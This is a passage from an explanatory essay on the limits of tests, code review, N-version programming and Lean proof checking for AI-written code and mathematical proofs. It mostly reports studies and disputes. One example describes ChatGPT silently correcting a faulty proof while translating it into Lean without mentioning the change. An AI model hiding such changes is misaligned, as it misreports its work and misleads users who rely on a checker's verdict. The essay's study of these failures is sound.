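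Even the tests from a new conversation missed three-quarters of the faults. Konstantinou and colleagues had left out the easiest faults, so the detection rate might be higher in ordinary work. A new conversation removes only the influence of the code, so a model that sees the shop owner's request for the first time may still add the tax before taking off the £10. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly found that taking the expected results from a written specification exposes more faults, but people still have to check those results.

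### Programs that people wrote separately

Another way to look for mistakes is to have several people write the same program separately and compare the results. In N-version programming, a system runs all the versions and uses the answer most of them give. Advocates of the method hoped that separately written programs would rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million random inputs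 and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one version. In one case, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One method is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is zero if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear on this point, so they blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry. A clearer request would have saved the shop owner,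 but it probably wouldn't have helped these programmers.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA who promoted N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the students in the experiment had worked without a disciplined development process and that 200 tests were too few. They also said that their own experiment, with a stricter process, had produced very few identical faults.

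In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA experiment had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed independently. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting only identical faults can miss shared failures. They also cited a NASA-led study, whose team included one of their critics, that tested 20 programs with 921,000 inputs and again found that failures were not independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how programmers work would not prevent many of these failures.

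This is one side's account of the dispute, but the NASA result strongly supports it. Knight and Leveson's claim was also narrower than their critics suggested. They rejected independence for one program and did not say that N-version programming was useless.

In their figures, a single version failed on about 1 input in 1,400 on average, while a majority vote among three failed on about 1 in 25,000. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about 1 in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have thought the system far safer than it was.

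In their reply, Knight and Leveson also cite a study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who write tests are prone to the same mistakes as people who write programs, so someone else writing the tests won't necessarily catch a shared error.

### Programs that AI agents wrote separately

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

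The most common mistake was again in geometry. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions measured the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

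Using different programming languages didn't prevent the overlap. In 81 of the 146 pairs where the programs were in different languages and both had failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting among groups of three programs removed many individual mistakes but not the mistakes the programs shared. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Those 419 failures remained because at least two of the three programs failed together. The experiment used only one specification, so the size of the benefit may differ with others.

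In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader experiment, with twelve models and 224 programming-contest problems. They first discarded programs that failed three basic tests. A vote among five of the remaining programs raised the rate of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of that improvement. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. The programs' failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. Both experiments fit the earlier finding that language models tend to give the same wrong answers.

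### What AI reviewers miss in instruction files

Reviewers can look for mistakes that tests don't cover. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied reviews of agent instruction files, which tell coding agents in ordinary language how to work on a project. Every agent that reads such a file may act on an error in it. Tests can't establish whether an instruction is necessary or up to date, so review is the main safeguard. Yet 72% of the 2,870 proposed changes in the study received no substantive review of the instruction file.

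Yang and colleagues took 1,912 concerns that people had raised about these files, checked that they were valid, and counted how many of them AI reviewers also raised. The three reviewers had access to the project's files. Codex raised 1.3% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together they raised 6.9%.

| What people had objected to | Concerns | Most that any one AI reviewer matched |
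|---|---|---|
| Outdated information | 69 | 5 (7%) |
| A command or link that doesn't work | 134 | 9 (7%) |
| A wrong fact | 199 | 10 (5%) |
| Missing information | 648 | 27 (4%) |
| An instruction that shouldn't exist | 98 | 5 (5%) |
| An instruction with no practical value | 146 | 1 (1%) |
| A reference to something that never existed | 38 | 0 |

The paper argues that AI reviewers do best when they can check a fact and worst when they have to judge whether an instruction is justified. It groups together four kinds of concern about whether an instruction was needed, well placed and meant for the right reader, and the best reviewer matched only 2.2% of that group. But the figures for individual kinds of concern don't fit this explanation very well. Reviewers matched about as many objections to an instruction's existence as to wrong facts. They also missed all 38 references to things that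 never existed, though searching the project's files could have exposed some of them. In one case, OpenCode praised a file's folder structure even though the file mentioned a folder that didn't exist.

The AI reviews may still have been useful despite their low scores, because the study gave no credit for valid problems that people hadn't raised. The study also didn't count false alarms, and it ran each AI reviewer only once. No second group of people reviewed the same files, so we don't know how many of the original concerns another person would also have raised.

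The weakness may also be specific to instruction files. Yang and colleagues cite a test on ordinary code in which single AI tools found 20% to 32% of the problems. They suggest an agent may review an instruction file badly because it also loads the file as its own instructions. Low effort was another factor, since about a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters.

### Checks that could catch the voucher error

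The best source for a test's expected result is a record that existed before the code. An old receipt showing that a £100 order with a voucher cost £108 would expose the shop's error. Without such a record, a colleague can read the original request and write down what a few orders should cost before seeing the code. If the colleague writes £108 and the program returns £110, someone has to ask the owner what the request meant. This check misses the error if the colleague also writes £110.

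Tests written by other people can also reject correct code. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that tests from open-source projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution.

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, can judge a change on more than its test results. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for three open-source projects. Most of the changes had passed the projects' own tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

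Reviewers would have turned down about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict the reviewers were. The adjustment matters because they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Some objections were about style, but others were that a change broke other code or didn't fix the problem. So even tests that weren't used to produce the code can miss serious faults.

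The result is better evidence about the limits of tests than about what current agents can do. The agents had only one attempt at each change and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise, and the newest models in the study date from 2025.

Maintainers would catch the voucher error only if they knew how the shop applied its discounts. Otherwise, they might read `price * 1.20 - 10` and find nothing wrong, because it would be correct under a different discount rule.

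The last chance to find an error is when people use the program. A crash is hard to miss, but a customer who pays £110 may never know that the total should have been £108. To find that error, the shop would have to compare its sales with something else, such as its accountant's calculations.

Rare faults can also take years to appear. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million inputs represented about twenty years of use. In one version of the missile-defence program, the mistake about points on a straight line caused 37 failures over that period, or roughly one every six months.

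### Whether developers know that AI is helping

Developers can also be wrong about the collaboration itself. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) recount in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The developers overestimated AI's effect by an average of 40 percentage points (METR, 2026), so they believed it had cut their time by about a fifth.

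The slowdown finding is probably out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

Becker and colleagues think the real benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which people expected AI to help most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off other developers.

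People's own estimates are still much higher than these measurements. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Those workers had newer tools and different jobs, so some of the gap could be real. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI increased the value of their work. METR suspects they were more cautious because they knew about the 2025 result.

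METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks by giving everyone the same one. The task was to make a program for training AI models run faster. Participants using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. Everyone in this pilot used AI, so the results don't show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

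## AI-written mathematical proofs and what a proof checker settles

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an internal AI model, with results on 372 open problems in mathematics. The next day it withdrew three because of a wrong sign. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI said in its public change history that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two other manuscripts relied on.

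A wrong sign can invalidate a proof that needs two quantities to cancel. Suppose an argument requires an object whose two measurements add up to zero, and the model calculates them as 6 and −6. If the second is really +6, the sum is 12 and the object is useless for the proof. A later paper that starts from the same object also fails, even if its own reasoning is correct.

People gave a model problems to solve and published what it wrote. They did not talk themselves into the error over a long conversation, as Allan Brooks did. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts were public under OpenAI's name with the mistake in them, and someone could have read every new line of the two dependent papers without finding it.

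It is unclear who found the error, so the case doesn't show that any particular kind of reviewer is better at finding errors. The number of withdrawals is also weak evidence of how many errors remain, because four days is not long enough for mathematicians to read 722 manuscripts closely. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal for research at this level.

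Leech and colleagues also report that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, the proof-checking program. The withdrawn argument was probably not among them, because Lean would have rejected the false step. With a complete Lean proof of the theorem, OpenAI could also have kept the result and corrected the manuscript. OpenAI had warned readers about the results without complete Lean proofs: "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

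Some results are left unformalised partly because formalising them takes a lot of work. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise. The paper could cite a deep theorem in one sentence, but that theorem was not yet in Lean's library, so the formal version had to prove it from scratch.

### How Lean checks a proof

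The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes formalising as rewriting a proof into code that Lean can verify. Here is a complete example, which shows that any whole number added to itself gives an even number:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : IsEven (n + n) := ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines a number n as even if n equals k + k for some k. The second line begins with the statement that n + n is even for every n. The proof comes after the last `:=`. It uses n itself as k, and `rfl` proves the resulting equation, whose two sides are the same expression.

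If the proof used n + 1 instead, Lean would compare n + n with (n + 1) + (n + 1), find that they differ, and reject the proof. It would also reject this error on page 150 of a longer proof, even if two experts and three AI models had approved it.

Lean is a large program, and large programs have bugs. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), its chief architect, explains how the developers limit the damage. Definitions and proofs use the same language, and a small core program, the kernel, has to approve every proof, however an AI model found it. Users can also export a proof and check it with a separate program. De Moura mentions two mathematicians who resolved a prize problem with a Lean proof that ChatGPT had generated. Because Lean checked the proof, they didn't have to rely on ChatGPT being right.

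Two loopholes in Lean proofs are easy to rule out. Lean lets people write `sorry` in place of a missing step so they can work on the rest first, and it lets them add their own assumptions, called axioms. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) count a formal proof as successful only if it uses neither `sorry` nor extra axioms. A single Lean command checks for both by listing the axioms behind a theorem.

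### A correct proof of a different statement

Suppose someone wants to prove that a bank's software never lets an account go below zero. An assistant writes this, and Lean accepts it:

```lean
theorem never_overdrawn (balance payment : Nat) :
    0 ≤ balance - payment := Nat.zero_le _
```

`Nat` stands for the whole numbers from zero upwards. Because these include no negatives, Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero, so 30 − 50 is 0. The theorem is therefore true whatever the balance and the payment were. In English, it seems to mean that the balance after a payment is at least zero, but it doesn't cover a customer who spends £50 from an account that holds £30.

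Replacing `Nat` with `Int`, Lean's name for whole numbers including negatives, would give the intended statement. That statement is false because 30 − 50 is then −20, so Lean would reject any attempt to prove it. The error is in one word of the original statement, and the proof checker doesn't check whether the statement is the intended one. Similarly, the tests for the voucher code encoded the assistant's misreading of the request.

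A statement can also be true because it applies to nothing. A theorem about every number greater than 5 and less than 3 is easy to prove, since no such number exists. In a real formalisation, the conflicting conditions might be hundreds of lines apart.

### The Navier-Stokes proof and the external force

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch from Quanta Magazine, puts the number of agents at 10,000. The problem concerns the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow:

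∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and ν its viscosity, or thickness. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the terms on the right side are what cause it. The last term, f, is an external force such as gravity. The question is whether the equations can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow becomes infinitely fast at some point, which can't happen in a real fluid.

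OpenAI proved that a fluid governed by the Navier-Stokes equations can blow up when an external force acts on it. Many specialists had wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without such a force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, accepts that the prize problem is settled but says "the most important problem is unsolved" (quoted in Howlett, *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*).

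The force matters because it lets a mathematician work backwards, choosing a flow that blows up and then calculating the force f that the equation requires. The difficulty is keeping the force smooth, without jumps or spikes, even at the moment when the flow is not. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, describe how OpenAI's argument does this. It starts from a flow whose speed grows without limit, which leaves a badly behaved term in the equation. Small, rapidly oscillating pulses cancel that term on average, and repeated corrections remove what remains until only a smooth force is left.

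OpenAI's proof answers the official question. Charles Fefferman's problem statement, written in 2000, gives solvers several options. A proof that flows always stay smooth must assume no external force, but a proof that a flow can break down may include one, as OpenAI's does under option C. Someone could therefore still prove that flows without a force always stay smooth, and OpenAI's theorem would remain true.

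Howlett reports that fluid dynamicists now take that possibility seriously. Less than two weeks after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't be extended to the case without a force, because the blow-up disappears when the force does. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), a later paper by Lei and Ren, shows that if the fluid is already moving, an arbitrarily weak force is enough to cause a blow-up. But the force must have a carefully designed shape, and Howlett reports that nothing like it would occur in nature.

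Not everyone thinks the version with a force is artificial. Diego Córdoba, who spent years with Luis Martínez-Zoroa developing the approach behind these results, points out that every known fluid is under some external force. The experts disagree about how much the theorem matters, not whether it is true, so checking the proof can't settle their disagreement.

### Where the written proof and the Lean proof differ

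OpenAI published its Navier-Stokes result both as a paper and as Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues found that the code doesn't check the paper line by line.

They use a problem from school algebra to show how this can happen. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. At x = 0 the original expression is 1 and the faulty version is −1, so the two can't be equal. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors without mentioning the change and returned a proof that Lean accepted. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

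The differences in the Navier-Stokes proof are more technical. At one point the paper solves an equation involving a function F and bounds the size of the solution. Its bound on the solution's first m derivatives (the rates of change, the rates of change of those, and so on) uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses the first m + 5, because the code sums a slightly different infinite series that requires one more derivative.

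The Lean bound is weaker, but F has derivatives of every order, so the fifth derivative always exists. Lean also accepted the final theorem built from these weaker bounds. In a second example, about the fluid's pressure, the paper and the code use different arguments and reach bounds that are hard to compare.

Bastounis and colleagues also had ChatGPT look for the first discrepancy, with a prompt that began by saying they were concerned about the translation. A sycophantic model might have agreed with them whatever the code contained, but ChatGPT's answer is easy to confirm because the Lean code has `w.length + 5` where the paper has m + 4.

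They argue that the Lean code establishes the theorem but doesn't check the written proof in OpenAI's paper, so the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from comparing a particular paper with a particular piece of code.

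The written argument matters even when the theorem is certain, because mathematicians reuse methods as well as results. If someone uses the four-derivative bound in another problem, where F has only m + 4 derivatives, the Lean proof does not guarantee that the bound holds there.

Lei and Ren have since written a two-part account of the argument that they hoped would be readable. In November they published a simplified proof, which replaces the long series of corrections with a finite construction. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite OpenAI's October manuscripts, which can be hard to follow and may lack citations.

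### The objection to the Connes counterexample

In another dispute, a critic argued that a theorem OpenAI had checked in Lean was about the wrong objects. The theorem was one of ten results the company released in early August 2026 in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can use a group to build another structure, called a von Neumann algebra, and two different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens if both groups satisfy two conditions, known as ICC and property (T). OpenAI's model constructed a counterexample, a pair of different groups that meet both conditions and produce the same algebra. The proof checker Lean accepted the model's 37,000-line proof.

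A day later J. L. Nielsen, of the University of Kansas, posted a paper arguing that the counterexample fails. 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, a Chinese-language news report, sets out the objection. Nielsen had traced the code from beginning to end, matching each object to the mathematics it was meant to represent, and concluded that one of the two groups meets neither condition. Nielsen offered three possible explanations:

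- The code's version of property (T) differs from the standard definition.
- The proof covers only part of the group, but the theorem applies it to the whole.
- The group in the code isn't the one that the accompanying document describes.

Nielsen added that the steps relevant to ICC deal with a transformed version of the group, so they don't directly cover some of the elements that matter. Nielsen was more cautious about the second group and conceded that the code might well prove ICC for it.

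This kind of objection is reasonable, since Lean could miss any of the three faults. But Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean, and they compiled. Unless Lean has a bug, it can't accept both a statement and its negation. If OpenAI's code proves that a group has property (T) and Nielsen's code proves that a group lacks it, the two must differ in the group or in the definition. Running Lean again can't show which version matches Connes's question.

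Small differences of this kind can reverse the answer. In one example, a group consists of operations that multiply a point with four whole-number coordinates by a certain kind of matrix and then shift it. A group is ICC if every operation, apart from doing nothing, turns into infinitely many different ones when other operations in the group relabel the points. The operation that sends each point x to −x meets this condition, because a shift that moves the origin to v turns it into x → 2v − x, and there are infinitely many choices of v.

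The same argument works for every operation whose matrix moves at least one point. A pure shift also meets the condition, because the matrices can turn it into infinitely many other shifts. The whole group is therefore ICC. But the condition fails if someone considers only the matrices, because x → −x stays the same however the points are relabelled.

That group comes from a paper Anthropic published, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*. The paper pairs the group with a twisted version of itself, proves that both are ICC and have property (T), and shows that they produce the same algebra. OpenAI's code also contains an untwisted group and a twisted one, and Nielsen objected mainly to the untwisted one.

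No one seems to have published a point-by-point reply to Nielsen. The Anthropic paper comes closest, because its pair refutes the conjecture regardless of what OpenAI's code contains. MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, also accepts OpenAI's counterexample and describes an infinite family of such groups that answers a further question from 2013. Connes's conjecture is false, and Nielsen was most likely mistaken about what the code shows.

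According to the news report, the conjecture was still open. An outside critic reads the work independently and can make mistakes of their own. Nielsen's objection deserved an answer because it included a specific group and two conditions that other mathematicians could check.

### What people still have to check

When a theorem has a complete Lean proof, people can know the proof is valid without reading it, but someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original question. According to Leech and colleagues, as of October 10 nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

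Checking that a formal statement matches the theorem it is meant to express can be a small job. One of the October papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a certain region. The theorem's formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard library, which many people had already used for other work. Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for a misleading statement.

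Checking a statement takes more work when it relies on new definitions, because each one can contain a mistake like the use of `Nat` in the bank example. Testing the definitions on cases with known answers helps. Evaluating 30 − 50 in Lean would have revealed the problem there, because subtraction on `Nat` gives 0 instead of −20.

A second person can also write a formal statement of the original question without seeing the first version. Lean can then check a proof that the two statements are equivalent, and if nobody can find one, that is a reason to look for a difference between them. This doesn't help if both people misunderstand the question in the same way, like the students who separately made the same mistake in geometry.

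Mistakes in formal statements are common enough to justify checking for them. The report on Nielsen's objection cites an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems that produced 4,833 findings, including theorems that were true only because they applied to nothing and assumptions that could be used to prove false statements. Everything the audit flagged had passed machine checking.

A proof of a faithful formal statement can still answer a question that few people were asking. In the Navier-Stokes case, the proof matched the formal statement and the statement matched the official problem, but many specialists were still disappointed. The official problem had allowed an external force since 2000, yet Howlett reports that, until OpenAI's proof, few fluid dynamicists had considered that the equations might blow up only when such a force is applied. It is worth asking specialists,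 before a model starts work, whether a proof of the exact statement would satisfy them.
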